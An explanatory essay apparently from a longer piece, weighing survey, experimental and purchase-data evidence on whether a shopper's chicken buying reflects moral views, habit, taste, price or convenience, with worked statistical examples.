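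The results were different for poultry, including the chicken that the Thursday shopper buys. Empathy for animals predicted how much poultry people ate about as well as the belief that meat is "nice" did. In Australia, the figures were −0.20 for empathy and 0.20 for "nice". In Germany they were −0.16 and 0.18, and the belief that meat is necessary was a slightly better predictor than either, at 0.21.

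There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about the result for "nice". Northrope and colleagues had planned to put only "normal" into the regression, and they added the other three justifications after seeing that "normal" had the weakest correlations with meat eating. However, they had predicted in advance that people who endorsed any of the four would eat more meat. The study also didn't measure habit, so it can't show whether liking would still predict intake if the regression included habit.

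Other surveys also find that people's stated views predict what they eat. In *Determinants of meat consumption*, a representative Latvian survey from 2023, attitudes to a sustainable diet, together with information, predicted eating less red and white meat. *Implicit attitudes and explicit cognitions jointly predict a reduced red meat intake*, by Muschalik, Crutzen and colleagues (2020), compared stated views with a reaction-time test. Dutch participants sorted pictures of red meat alongside pleasant words such as "love" and unpleasant ones such as "death". Faster responses when meat shared a key with the pleasant words were treated as a sign of more positive automatic feelings about meat. Of the 1,790 people who began the study, 556 were still taking part three months later. Only the stated views, which included the pros and cons people saw and their confidence that they could eat less,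 predicted red meat intake directly. Automatic feelings predicted it only in combination with that confidence. The result counts against the idea that what people say about meat has no bearing on what they eat, although the test measured automatic liking rather than habit.

### Predicting plans instead of meals

Several recent studies cited on this question measured only intentions. *Predictors of Eating Less Meat and More Plant-Based Food* covered 1,003 Polish adults, of whom 42 per cent said they meant to eat less meat in the following year. Each extra point of pleasure in meat, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of planning this by 54 per cent, and each extra point of negative feeling about meat roughly doubled them. The two effects are almost the same size, since losing a point of pleasure would multiply the odds by about 2.2 (1/0.46). The negative feelings were partly moral. The three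 statements used to measure them were that eating meat is disrespectful towards life and the environment, that it reminds the person of the death and suffering of animals, and that it reminds them of diseases.

For *Association of Meat Attachment with Intention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, Kim and Maeng (2025) surveyed more than 1,400 people in their twenties in South Korea. Those who felt they depended on meat were less likely to plan to cut down (β = −0.20). A scale called "affinity", which despite its name measures how readily people connect meat with the pain and death of animals, also predicted intentions (β = 0.10). Pleasure did not (β = −0.007). Kim and Maeng list studies from China, Poland and New Zealand in which it did, so the order of the predictors seems to vary by country, and perhaps by age.

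Intentions carry over into reported behaviour to some extent, even among people who eat a lot of meat. Caso, Trinchera and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a healthy and sustainable diet*, surveyed 524 Italians and 513 French people who ate red or processed meat more than four times a week. Those who intended to cut down were much more likely to report having done so. One of the key predictors was the *personal norm*, a person's belief that an action is right or wrong. This is close to a moral attitude, and it mattered even in this group, where one might expect it to have lost its influence.

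### A survey in which habit added nothing

The clearest evidence against habit as a predictor comes from a two-wave survey in the UK. In the first wave, 737 meat eaters answered questions about eating less meat. Four weeks later, 468 of them reported what they had done. The full model explained 57 per cent of the variance in intentions, with attitude the strongest predictor. The model also explained 31 per cent of the variance in reported behaviour, and intention accounted for nearly all of that. Past behaviour added a little, but habit did not significantly improve the prediction of intentions or behaviour.

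This result deserves to be taken seriously because the survey used a national quota sample, was larger than the Norwegian study, and measured intentions before behaviour. It also measured habit and past behaviour separately, which many studies don't. If habit regularly kept people from acting on their intentions, the results should have shown some sign of it.

But the survey asked participants how often they had *reduced* the meat they bought and ate in the past four weeks, from "not at all" to "very frequently", not how much meat they ate. A man who went from two burgers a day to one would score high, while a woman who has had chicken once a week for years would score at the bottom, even though she eats less meat. Habit could predict how much each of them eats very well and still not predict these answers, so the survey doesn't contradict Rees and Bamberg, whose result was about intake.

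The habit scores are also odd. The single habit question reportedly asked how automatic buying meat had become, and the question on past behaviour asked how often people bought it. Yet scores on both correlated positively with intending to eat less meat and with later reports of having done so. The average answer for past behaviour was also only 2.9 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (all the time), even though the sample was of meat eaters. These results would make more sense if high scores meant buying *less* meat. The survey may therefore have measured a habit of cutting down, in which case its results are weak evidence about whether a habit of buying meat keeps people from eating less of it. Recruiters had also advertised the survey as a study of climate change, which could have made people's opinions about the climate affect their answers more than usual.

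There are other reasons to doubt that habit is the main thing stopping people from changing. Huang and colleagues found no significant direct link between habit and how often people ate any of the five foods they studied, though only 86 of their 424 respondents answered about meat. In the UK study of people who meant to cut down, Laffan and colleagues found that lapses were more likely at non-routine meals, in pleasant situations, and when taste and craving mattered to the choice, although habit should be strongest at routine meals. Habit may strongly influence how much meat people normally eat, while temptation and company may do more to make them break their plans to eat less.

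### What happens when people rank their reasons

A simpler method is to ask people what matters to them when they choose food. The newest surveys of this kind seem at first to support the finding strongly:

| Survey | What it asked | Leading answers | Animals and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The meatball matchup*, US campus, 116 people | How important each factor is in choosing between animal and plant-based meat, 0 to 100 | Flavour 82, texture 65, familiarity 60, health 53 | Animal welfare 25, climate 28 |
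| *Exploring food choices among educated adults in the United Arab Emirates* | Which motives are very important in daily food choice | Sensory appeal 56%, price and health 42% each, convenience 39% | Ecological and ethical motives 24% |
| *Consumption patterns and key motivational drivers*, Spain | Reasons for using meat | Taste 41%, pleasure 36%, availability 31% | Not in the top three |
| Richter and colleagues, Germany, 2,438 people who at least sometimes avoid meat | Reasons for avoiding it | Health 87%, climate and environment 78% | Animal welfare 69% |

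The German figures show how much people's answers depend on the question. Someone who orders a steak on Friday for the taste and skips meat on Monday for the animals' sake could put taste first in one kind of survey and ethics near the top in the other.

The most careful of the new surveys is *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives* (Jaeger, Andersen and Prescott, 2026), which used *best–worst scaling* with 5,111 UK adults. Participants saw eleven sets of five motives and picked the most and least important in each. Every motive appeared five times, so its score could range from −5 (always the least important) to +5 (always the most important). This method stops people from calling everything important to make a good impression. Sensory appeal was most characteristic of the groups that ate meat, and animal welfare was most characteristic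 of vegetarians and vegans. Health wasn't particularly characteristic of any dietary group.

A drawback of this method is that each person's scores always add up to zero. Somebody who cares a great deal about animals, but slightly more about taste, price and her family's health, may get a low score for animals. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show a motive's relative importance, not whether it matters in absolute terms.

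Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show what causes people to eat meat. If everyone on the US campus had rated flavour at exactly 82, flavour would have been the most important factor and would have explained none of the differences between students. An importance rating also doesn't show which food a factor leads someone to choose. A student who says that price is very important might buy chicken because it costs less than beef, or beans because they cost less than chicken. In the Spanish survey, people gave the same three leading reasons for eating eggs as for eating meat, in the same order. Taste, pleasure and having the food in the house may explain why people eat most things, but they don't help much to explain why people choose meat over other foods.

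People can also be wrong about what influences them. The US students put social and cultural norms last, at 24 out of 100. Yet *Situations matter for meat consumption* (Wowra, Joanes and colleagues, 2024), a German diary study, found that at 1,128 shared meals, the odds that participants ate meat were 65 times higher if their companions were eating it than if they weren't. If a person would eat meat at 20 per cent of meals with companions who didn't (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 65 means they would eat it at about 94 per cent of meals with companions who did. Much of this must come from people sharing a dish, or choosing friends who eat as they do, so it isn't a measure of social pressure. But the association is much larger than any in the attitude studies, few of which cover who people eat with.

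### Where the comparison goes wrong

The regressions have problems of their own, and several of them favour habit and taste over moral attitudes.

**Habit scales often measure past eating.** In *Determinants of Purchase Intention for Meat-Based Chilled Ready Meals in New Zealand*, habit was the strongest predictor of intending to buy the meals (β = 0.54). But the habit scale included statements such as "I eat ready meals at least once a week", so the result shows only that people who buy ready meals expect to go on buying them. The Polish study also used eating frequency as its measure of habit. A better scale measures how automatic the behaviour is, as *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* does with the statement "Eating meat is something I do automatically". Even then, people may infer their answers from how often they eat meat, since they have no obvious way to observe how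 little they think about it.

When researchers do measure both, the two are hard to separate. In the two-wave UK survey, habit and past behaviour had a correlation of 0.72. If a regression contains just these two predictors, the coefficient for habit is

β(habit) = (*r*(habit, outcome) − 0.72 × *r*(past, outcome)) / (1 − 0.72²)

Suppose that past behaviour correlates with the outcome at 0.40 and habit at 0.30. Past behaviour then gets a coefficient of about 0.38 and habit gets about 0.02. Swapping the two correlations swaps the coefficients. A small difference in correlation, which could come from one question being a little clearer than the other, can therefore make habit seem either useless or powerful.

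Moral questions are often broader than the act of eating meat. One item on the speciesism scale is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". A person can agree with that and never eat chicken, or disagree and eat it daily. A question about whether meat tastes nice is much closer to the act, which gives it an advantage as a predictor. In Northrope and colleagues' data, the narrower moral measure, empathy (pity for the animal in the picture), still predicted intake in three of the four regressions on red meat and poultry. Speciesism added no predictive power in any of them, even though it correlated with intake on its own. The two moral measures were strongly correlated (−0.57 in Australia and −0.63 in Germany), so the association with intake that they shared mostly appeared in the regressions as an effect of empathy.

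**Many studies leave out vegetarians.** The UK survey excluded them, the Polish study required participants to eat meat at least weekly, and Muschalik and colleagues required them to eat red meat at least monthly. This is reasonable for studying how people cut down on meat, but it means the studies compare moral views with other predictors only after removing the people whose moral views have most affected their diet.

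Northrope and colleagues included vegetarians and vegans in their analysis of intake, but the averages they published for each group allow a rough estimate of the correlations among meat eaters alone. Excluding vegetarians and vegans weakens the correlations for both empathy and "nice", and the moral predictor, empathy, weakens more. In Australia, the correlation between empathy and red meat goes from −0.40 to about −0.25, and the correlation for "nice" goes from 0.51 to about 0.42. In Germany, where a fifth of the sample ate no meat, empathy goes from −0.37 to about −0.13 and "nice" from 0.42 to about 0.26.

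Whether the analysis should include vegetarians depends on the question. They don't belong in the data if the aim is to explain why some meat eaters eat more than others. But leaving them out biases a test of whether people's moral views affect how much meat they eat, because it excludes anyone who has stopped because of those views. Including vegetarians creates a different problem, since they had to rate reasons they *might* have for eating meat.

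**People report their own intake.** Someone who has just told a researcher that she feels sorry for pigs may under-report how much bacon she eats, which would make empathy look like a better predictor than it is. Across many kinds of behaviour, the theory of planned behaviour explains observed behaviour less well than self-reported behaviour. Diaries help with memory, but some people stop filling them in. In Wowra and colleagues' study, participants who ate less meat on the first day were more likely to complete all five days. Misreporting can also make habit look like a better predictor than it is, because a person who thinks of himself as a big meat eater might exaggerate both his habit and his intake.

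**Attitudes may work through intentions.** In the theory, an attitude affects behaviour mainly by changing what people intend. If that is the only route, the expected correlation between attitude and behaviour is the product of the two steps. With the averages from the meta-analysis, that is

0.54 × 0.45 ≈ 0.24

which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance. Adding another step shrinks it further, and moral beliefs are often a step further back. In Caso and colleagues' model, personal norms shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. A weak link between morals and meals is therefore what the theory predicts even when morals matter at every stage. And if a regression includes intention as well, the coefficient for moral beliefs could be close to zero, because the regression compares people with the same intention and ignores how they came to have it.

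Where the moral associations do appear, they need not be causal. In the survey by Hajer and colleagues, political orientation was the strongest predictor of both concern for farm animals and how often people ate meat, and it might influence the two separately.

### How much of the finding survives

The claim about taste has the strongest support. Enjoying meat predicts eating more of it in both Australia and Germany, for both red meat and poultry, whether or not the analysis includes vegetarians. But enjoyment is clearly a better predictor than moral feeling only for red meat, and enjoying a taste is itself an evaluation.

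Habit was the best predictor of intake in the studies by Zur and Klöckner and by Rees and Bamberg, which together had 649 participants and relied on people's descriptions of their own routines. We can conclude that people who describe their meat eating as automatic eat more meat, but not that the automaticity makes them eat more or would stop them from eating less.

Moral attitudes also predict meat eating, and more strongly when the questions are closely tied to eating meat, when the sample includes vegetarians, and when the study measures what people plan to eat rather than what they eat. These studies fall well short of showing that a shopper's concern for chickens has no bearing on her diet.

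This research design can tell us very little about the effects of price and convenience. Shoppers in the same country at the same time face similar prices, so price can't explain many of the differences between them, even if doubling the price of chicken would halve how much they all bought. Incomes do differ, but in the Polish study people's financial situation made no difference to whether they planned to eat less meat. The closest measure of convenience is perceived control, and in Northrope and colleagues' study its correlations with meat eating were at least as strong as those for liking (−0.54 with red meat in Australia and −0.55 with poultry in Germany). But a person might say that eating less meat would be hard because she can't cook lentils, she craves meat, or her children would complain. Vegetarians said it would be easy, since they already ate no meat.

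## Telling habit apart from preference

An observer can't tell from the Thursday shopper's fifty or so chicken purchases a year whether she buys out of habit or preference, because people also repeat what they like. Survey scales of habit don't settle it either, for the reasons already given. The observer needs a situation where habit and preference would lead the shopper to do different things.

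### Making the outcome worse

The standard way to tell habit from preference is what psychologists call an *outcome-devaluation test*. They make the result of an action less appealing and see whether the person keeps doing it. Someone who acts for the result should cut back, while someone acting out of habit should carry on, at least for a while.

The procedure comes from the research on rats described earlier, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains it. Researchers teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they let it eat its fill of pellets or make it feel sick after eating them. They then put it back with the lever disconnected, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. Rats with only moderate training press less for food they have gone off, but extensively trained rats don't.

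Wendy Wood and David Neal, two of the psychologists who argue that habits don't depend on goals, published the best-known human version with two other researchers in 2011. In one experiment, 98 people watched 15 minutes of film trailers in a campus cinema, and 60 others watched music videos in a campus meeting room. Everyone received a box of about 60 grams of popcorn, either an hour old or a week old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

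People rated their liking for the stale popcorn at 2.7 out of 7, against 3.6 for the fresh, and those who often ate popcorn at the cinema disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. Yet in the cinema these habitual eaters ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was stale or fresh, while in the meeting room they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

In the other experiment, all 89 participants sat in the cinema, and a handle on the box kept one hand busy, so that some had to eat with their usual hand and some with the other. Again, habitual eaters using their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, while those using the other hand ate less of the stale. The table gives the estimated difference in the amount eaten between stale and fresh popcorn, in percentage points of the box. Differences in brackets are not statistically significant by conventional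 standards.

| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 less | 20 less | (10 less) |
| Meeting room | (11 less) | 17 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand | (12 less) | (1 less) | (9 more) |
| Cinema, other hand | (no difference) | 6 less | (13 less) |

The results support the idea that a familiar setting and a practised movement can keep people eating food they dislike, but the evidence is limited. The estimate for habitual eaters in the cinema is compatible with anything from 23 points less stale popcorn than fresh to 4 points more, so the experiment didn't establish that they ate equal amounts. Habit was also measured by how often people ate popcorn at the cinema, and frequent eaters may differ from other people in other ways. The researchers left out 31 people who refused the popcorn or didn't eat any. The experiments therefore measured how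 much people eat once they have the food, not what they choose to buy.

Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the popcorn experiment with meat. The closest evidence comes from food scares. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Consumers Had Short-Term Response to First BSE Announcements*, Americans reacted only briefly to the first news of mad cow disease. Surveys suggest that the news made people more aware of the disease without making them think it a greater risk. If so, it gave them no reason to stop buying beef, and the fact that they kept buying it isn't evidence that habit overcame fear.

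A better test with meat would change both the chicken and the place where customers order it. A canteen could switch to chicken from a farm that treats its birds worse, tell a random half of its regular customers about the switch, and serve half of each group at a new counter. Customers who care about the birds but order out of habit should mostly ignore the news at the old counter and respond to it at the new one, while customers who don't care should ignore it at both. Serving overcooked chicken would be closer to the popcorn experiments, but it would test only whether habit can override taste.

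### Whether a habit still serves a goal

Even if habitual cinemagoers eat popcorn they dislike, they might be eating it for a reason. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that habitual behaviour responds to changes in reward, but more slowly than other behaviour, because people pay less attention to its consequences. If a habit continues long after it has stopped serving its original goal, they think it probably now serves a different one.

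Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* illustrates the dispute with someone who sets out for the shops one morning and absent-mindedly drives to work. On Wood's account, the familiar road triggered the usual drive, while the rival account holds that the person was still acting on some goal, perhaps a leftover one of getting to work.

The psychologist De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, suggests a goal that could explain the popcorn result. For people who always have popcorn at the cinema, a film may feel incomplete without it, so even stale popcorn is better than none. If so, these people weren't eating for the flavour that the experimenters had spoiled. De Houwer describes a laboratory game in which something similar seems to have happened. Players pressed keys to get pictures of fruit, some of which were worth points. Making a fruit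 worthless had little effect on how they pressed, which looked like habit. But changing the value of the points did affect their behaviour, so they seem to have been playing for points.

Wood and colleagues reply that if habitual eaters had valued the stale popcorn, they would have said they liked it more. But a person can dislike the popcorn and still want to be eating popcorn during a film. The experiment with the handles provides a better reply. The wish to eat popcorn during a film shouldn't depend on which hand a person uses, yet habitual eaters became fussier when they had to use their non-dominant hand. A defender of the goal account could say that the awkwardness made stale popcorn no longer worth the effort. Habit is the simpler explanation, but the result supporting it is borderline and comes from a small experiment.

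Wood and colleagues also have evidence that habits and goals respond to different influences. Occasional Facebook users posted more often when their posts got more likes, but frequent users didn't. When Facebook changed its layout in 2008, frequent users posted less and occasional users posted more. If both groups had been pursuing the same goal in the same way, likes and layout should have affected them similarly. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer and co-authors argue that Wood and colleagues dismiss goals too easily, and that some of the data Wood and colleagues reanalysed support goal-based explanations when examined more closely. But De Houwer accepts that if further studies fail to support a proposed goal, researchers should be willing to call the behaviour habitual.

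On either account, the shopper's purchases don't show that she weighed the birds' lives against her dinner and decided that dinner mattered more. If Kruglanski and Szumowska are right, buying chicken serves something she wants now. But that could be as minor as wanting Thursday to feel normal, and an observer would have to make each possible goal unappealing to her in turn to find out which it was. If Wood and colleagues are right, buying chicken may not serve anything she wants now.

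The accounts do differ on what it would mean if she kept buying chicken after learning how farms treat the birds. If habits follow rewards slowly, a shopper who cares should gradually buy less, so another year of unchanged purchases would suggest that she doesn't care much. But *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, which takes Wood's side, argues that changing people's intentions has only a limited effect on the memories behind their habits. In that case she could care a lot and still keep buying chicken until something about the shop or her route home changed.

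Wood and colleagues describe an experiment with sugary drinks that makes this more plausible. Participants received a message about the health risks of sugar, some of them after a tiring task. The tired participants found the message more persuasive than the rested ones did. But when participants later tasted drinks, the tired ones with a strong habit of having sugary drinks kept drinking them, while rested participants and those with weak habits avoided them. The shopper might likewise be sincerely persuaded by what she reads about chickens and still pick up the usual pack after a day's work. Her purchases on a free Saturday morning may be better evidence of her views.

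### Why habits are hard to create in the laboratory

If repetition turns a chosen action into a habit, then the more people practise an action, the less their behaviour should change when researchers make its reward less appealing. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one experiment had shown this in humans. Participants trained for either one day or three to press keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

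De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the equipment from one wrist in full view. The students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for that side.

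Two other teams also failed to repeat the snack result. Many of their participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after a single day's training, so these teams suggested a different conclusion, that the task creates habits almost at once. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many participants still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it on the spot and might like it later, when they were no longer full.

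Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested this with money instead of food. They taught 107 students to press keys for rewards, then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most students adjusted, and three days of training made them no more habitual than one day did. Those who kept pressing for it were more likely to have misunderstood the change. In the two teams' original data, people were also more likely to seem to act from habit when the attempt to put them off the snack had failed.

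In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the link between pressing a key and getting a reward. Participants first learned that pressing brought a reward 60 per cent of the time and that not pressing brought nothing. Then the rule changed, and not pressing brought a reward 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment, participants practised one key in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. When the rule changed, their responses fell from about 0.9 a second to a little under 0.4 for both keys. Extra practice made no difference in any of the three experiments.

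None of this shows that people lack habits. The participants were mostly alert students doing a new task for a few days, whereas the shopper has years of practice and is thinking about other things. Habits also seem easier to find when people are in a hurry. Wood and colleagues describe another experiment in which people practised pressing particular keys in response to unfamiliar letters, and the researchers then changed the correct keys. Participants pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but went back to the old ones when rushed. They still had the habit, but could override it if they had time to think.

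Still, the failures make it harder to argue that someone who has done a thing hundreds of times must be doing it automatically. They also suggest that researchers studying meat eating should confirm that the change made meat less attractive to a person before attributing that person's persistence to habit. A fall in the group's average rating isn't enough, because some people in the group may not have minded the change.

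### Stored reward or mere repetition

If the shopper's purchases are habitual, what they reveal about her depends on what a habit stores. Some researchers treat a habit as a stored estimate of how rewarding an action has been. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig instead propose "habits without values". In their computational model, as Wood and colleagues describe it, one part selects actions for their outcomes, and a separate habit module selects whatever the person has often done before, regardless of outcome. A third part sets the weight given to each.

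A simplified version shows how far apart the two ideas are. Let *V* be the stored reward from chicken dinners and *r* the enjoyment she gets from the latest one. Let *H* be the strength of a habit based on repetition, and let *a* be 1 if she buys chicken this week and 0 if she doesn't. Each week, the stored quantity moves a tenth of the way towards the latest experience:

new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*)

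new *H* = *H* + 0.1 × (*a* − *H*)

After years of good chicken dinners, both *V* and *H* are close to 1. Then she reads about broiler farms, and her enjoyment drops to 0.2. If her habit stores reward, *V* falls to 0.48 after ten more dinners and 0.30 after twenty. If bean stew has a stored value of 0.5, she switches to it after ten weeks. But if her habit stores repetition, *H* stays close to 1 for as long as she keeps buying chicken, however little she enjoys it, and can weaken only if something interrupts the purchases.

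If habits reflect how rewarding an action has been, her habit is some evidence of what she has enjoyed. It is still poor evidence of her concern for chickens, because that concern would affect the habit only by making dinner less pleasant. If habits instead reflect how often an action has been repeated, even her past enjoyment is in doubt. She might have started buying chicken because a former flatmate always cooked it, or because the nearest shop sold little else, and then continued, so an observer would need to know how the routine began.

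The popcorn experiments can't separate habit from preference, because one stale box would barely change how rewarding people expect popcorn to be after years of eating it. A better test would have people repeat an action that had never been rewarding and see whether it became habitual.

The shopper's own explanation may not help much, since people tend to overlook their habits. People can also infer their goals from their habits, according to *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007). She may notice that she always buys chicken and conclude that she loves it. When the popcorn researchers asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good or gave a similar answer.

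### Finding habit in purchase records

Economists usually work from purchase records rather than experiments, and they often find that people who bought a product last time are more likely to buy it this time. They call this pattern *state dependence*. In *Comment on: A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit*, the economist Ariel Pakes (2023) lists habit as only one possible reason. Others include learning about a product, not bothering to reconsider, and lasting differences between shoppers that the data don't record.

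Those lasting differences can look exactly like habit. Suppose that half of all shoppers buy meat on 90 per cent of their trips and the other half on 30 per cent. None of them has any habit, so what a shopper bought last time has no effect on what she buys next. Across both groups, people buy meat on 60 per cent of trips. The share who buy it on two trips in a row is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.45

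So someone who bought meat last time buys it again with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The share who skip it and then buy it is

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.15

and someone who didn't buy meat last time therefore buys it with probability 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. Buying meat once seems to double the chance of buying it again, although it has no effect on anyone. All it does is help identify who is who. Of the shoppers who bought meat last time, 75 per cent are frequent buyers, compared with only 12.5 per cent of those who didn't.

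A longer record helps because the economist can look at the order of the purchases. In this example, someone who buys meat on two trips out of three is equally likely to skip it on the first, second or third trip (each pattern has a probability of 0.072). If buying meat made the next purchase more likely, skipping the second trip would be rarer than the other two patterns. But purchases can also cluster because circumstances change. A shopper might buy meat every week while her son is home from university and then stop when he leaves.

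A temporary price cut is better evidence, particularly if the shop offers it to randomly chosen customers. Suppose a month of cheap chicken raises the infrequent buyers' purchases from 30 to 60 per cent of trips. If they have stable tastes and no habit, they should return to 30 per cent as soon as the price goes back up. If they are still buying chicken on 45 per cent of trips a month after that, the extra purchases have probably created a habit.

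Even this test isn't conclusive. People may fill their freezers while chicken is cheap and buy less afterwards, which would hide a new habit. Or they may discover a recipe they like and keep buying more chicken for that reason, not out of habit. Such discoveries are less likely with a food as familiar as chicken than with a new plant-based substitute, so the test works better for meat than for its replacements.

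The test also shows how a habit forms, but not whether an established habit keeps a person from what she wants. Looking at what a shopper ignores may be more useful for that. In *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, Camerer and Li describe a model in which people slip into habit when the usual choice has been reliably rewarding. They say the model makes distinctive predictions about how people respond to changes in price and quality. A shopper on autopilot should miss a discount on beans, because she isn't looking at them, but notice if her usual chicken got worse. A shopper who compares her options each week should notice both.

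Moving house is another natural test. In research that Wood and colleagues review, people who had recently moved responded more to a campaign for greener behaviour than long-standing residents did. Students who changed university kept exercising regardless of their intentions if they exercised in a similar place, such as an indoor track, but in a different place they continued only if they strongly intended to. If the Thursday shopper moved and soon began buying beans at her new supermarket, her old purchases would look more like habit, whereas if she went looking for the chicken, they would look more like preference. The new shop would need similar prices and stock, since differences in these could also explain the change.

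Economists also disagree about whether shoppers anticipate their habits. Pakes divides the research into models in which people consider only the present choice and models in which they look ahead. A forward-looking shopper would know that buying chicken this week makes her more likely to buy it next week, and would take that into account. If so, her habit is partly chosen, and an observer has more reason to treat it as an expression of her preferences. But this foresight is an assumption of the model, and it doesn't fit someone who fell into a routine without noticing.

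### When people try to eat less meat

Researchers can also separate habit from preference by studying people who have decided to eat less meat. The UK study by Laffan and colleagues asked such people, on up to two days, about the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner. It recorded what they ate, whether they had wanted meat and, if they ate it, whether they regretted it.

The participants wanted meat at 33 per cent of meals, more often than they ate it, and they regretted a little under half of the meals at which they did eat it. At least by their own account, then, their meat meals were neither all failures of will nor all expressions of a settled preference.

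About half of those who planned to eat less meat gave animal welfare as a reason. Among the people whose meals the study followed, those with this motive were less likely than the others to want meat and more likely to regret eating it, but the study found no link between the motive and whether they ate meat. A preference learner given only data on what these people ate could miss this difference in what they cared about. The motive may still have affected what they ate, since everyone in the comparison was already trying to cut down and people could give several reasons.

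The lapses don't look much like habitual popcorn eating. They were more common at non-routine meals and in restaurants and cafés, and people were less likely to eat meat at work than at home. Company mattered mainly when the other people were eating meat. After accounting for that, eating with a partner, friends or family no longer made people more likely to eat meat, and in some cases made it less likely. Laffan and colleagues conclude that people lapse in these situations more because the pleasure tempts them than out of habit.

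Their data don't rule out habit, though. Participants said whether each meal was routine, not how automatically they chose it. Some may also have already cut meat from their weekday lunches, so that they were mainly at risk of eating it at restaurants and Sunday dinners. And ordering steak when eating out can itself be a habit. The distinction matters because habit and temptation may need different remedies. In a diary study cited by Wood and colleagues, people controlled unwanted habits best by watching themselves closely, and temptations best by distracting themselves.

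The German trial *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* tested whether advice could help people act on such a plan. Its 156 students ate meat at least four times a week and were willing to eat less. They ate as usual for a week and kept a diary. The researchers then asked all of them to cut down for three weeks. One group got daily tips on changing their surroundings, such as picking restaurants with good vegetarian dishes. Another got tips on managing their thoughts, such as thinking about the consequences of eating meat. A third got both kinds, and a control group got only reminders to fill in the diary.

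Across all the groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from 59 to 72 per cent. When students did eat meat, their portions shrank from about 112 to 99 grams. The odds of a meat-free meal rose more in the groups that received the tips, but total meat intake didn't fall clearly more with tips than without. The control group cut its intake by about 17 grams per meal, compared with 14 to 21 grams in the other groups. The reductions persisted in a follow-up week a month later among the 132 students who took part.

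The change in the control group is the most useful result for telling habit from preference. These students were asked to do something they already wanted to do, and they kept a diary that made them notice their meals every evening. They got no new argument against eating meat, no cheaper beans and no advice. If the request and diary were enough to change what they ate, their usual diet had probably contained more meat than they wanted, partly because they weren't paying attention. But they had been recruited and paid for a study about eating less meat, so they may have tried to please the researchers or under-reported what they ate. The trial also had no group without a diary or a request to cut down, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

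Habit scores also fell, most of all among students who received both kinds of tips. The lower scores could be a result of eating less meat rather than a cause of it. Students reported whether they ate meat automatically, and someone who has just spent three weeks thinking about every meal will naturally say no.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. The trial's paper cites two earlier studies of young adults, one of a month-long meat-free pledge and the other of a month-long challenge to eat less meat. The pledge and the challenge both reduced meat intake at first, but the effect of the pledge had faded one month later, and that of the challenge three months later. The participants may have slipped back into routines they would rather have left behind, or they may have been happy to give up some meat for only a month.

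## Interpreting the effects of price and convenience

Two of the reasons the Thursday shopper gave the pollster were that chicken costs less than most alternatives and that dinner is ready in half an hour. Researchers can test the effects of price and convenience more directly than those of habit, because a shop can change a price and a canteen can move a dish. It is harder to infer her values from the results.

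### How much purchases respond to meat prices

Economists use *elasticity* to measure how much purchases respond to price. The own-price elasticity of chicken is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in its price. Suppose a supermarket raises the price of a pack by 10 per cent, from £4.00 to £4.40, and weekly sales fall by 6 per cent, from 1,000 packs to 940. The elasticity is −6/10, or −0.6. If sales of tinned beans rise by 2 per cent in the same week, the *cross-price elasticity* of beans with respect to the price of chicken is 2/10, or 0.2. Goods with a positive cross-price elasticity are called *substitutes*, and goods with a negative one, such as burgers and buns, are called *complements*.

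For the newest US estimates, Luke, Tonsor and Schroeder (2026), in *U.S. meat demand elasticity estimates*, fitted the same model to two sets of monthly data from 2009 to 2018, one from government price surveys and supply figures and the other from supermarket checkouts. Tonsor and Bina (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Price Effects of Meat Alternatives on Beef, Pork, and Chicken Retail Demand*, used weekly checkout data for 2022.

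| Own-price elasticity | Beef | Pork | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke and colleagues, government data | −0.33 | −0.98 | −0.63 |
| Luke and colleagues, till data | −0.50 | −2.02 | −1.11 |
| Tonsor and Bina, till data | −0.26 | −1.12 | −0.04 |

In all three rows, people cut back on pork much more than on beef when prices rise. For chicken, the estimates range from almost no response to one slightly larger than the price change. The −0.04 for chicken and the −0.33 for beef are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates also vary by place. Tonsor and Lusk (2024) estimate elasticities for pork loin from −0.76 to −2.38 across 50 US markets. The Unjournal's *Can a food-demand elasticity carry the weight we put on it?*, a provisional survey of the evidence, reports a validation exercise in which standard estimates from till data failed badly. An elasticity roughly summarizes how one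 population responded in one period, so it isn't a fixed fact about what people want.

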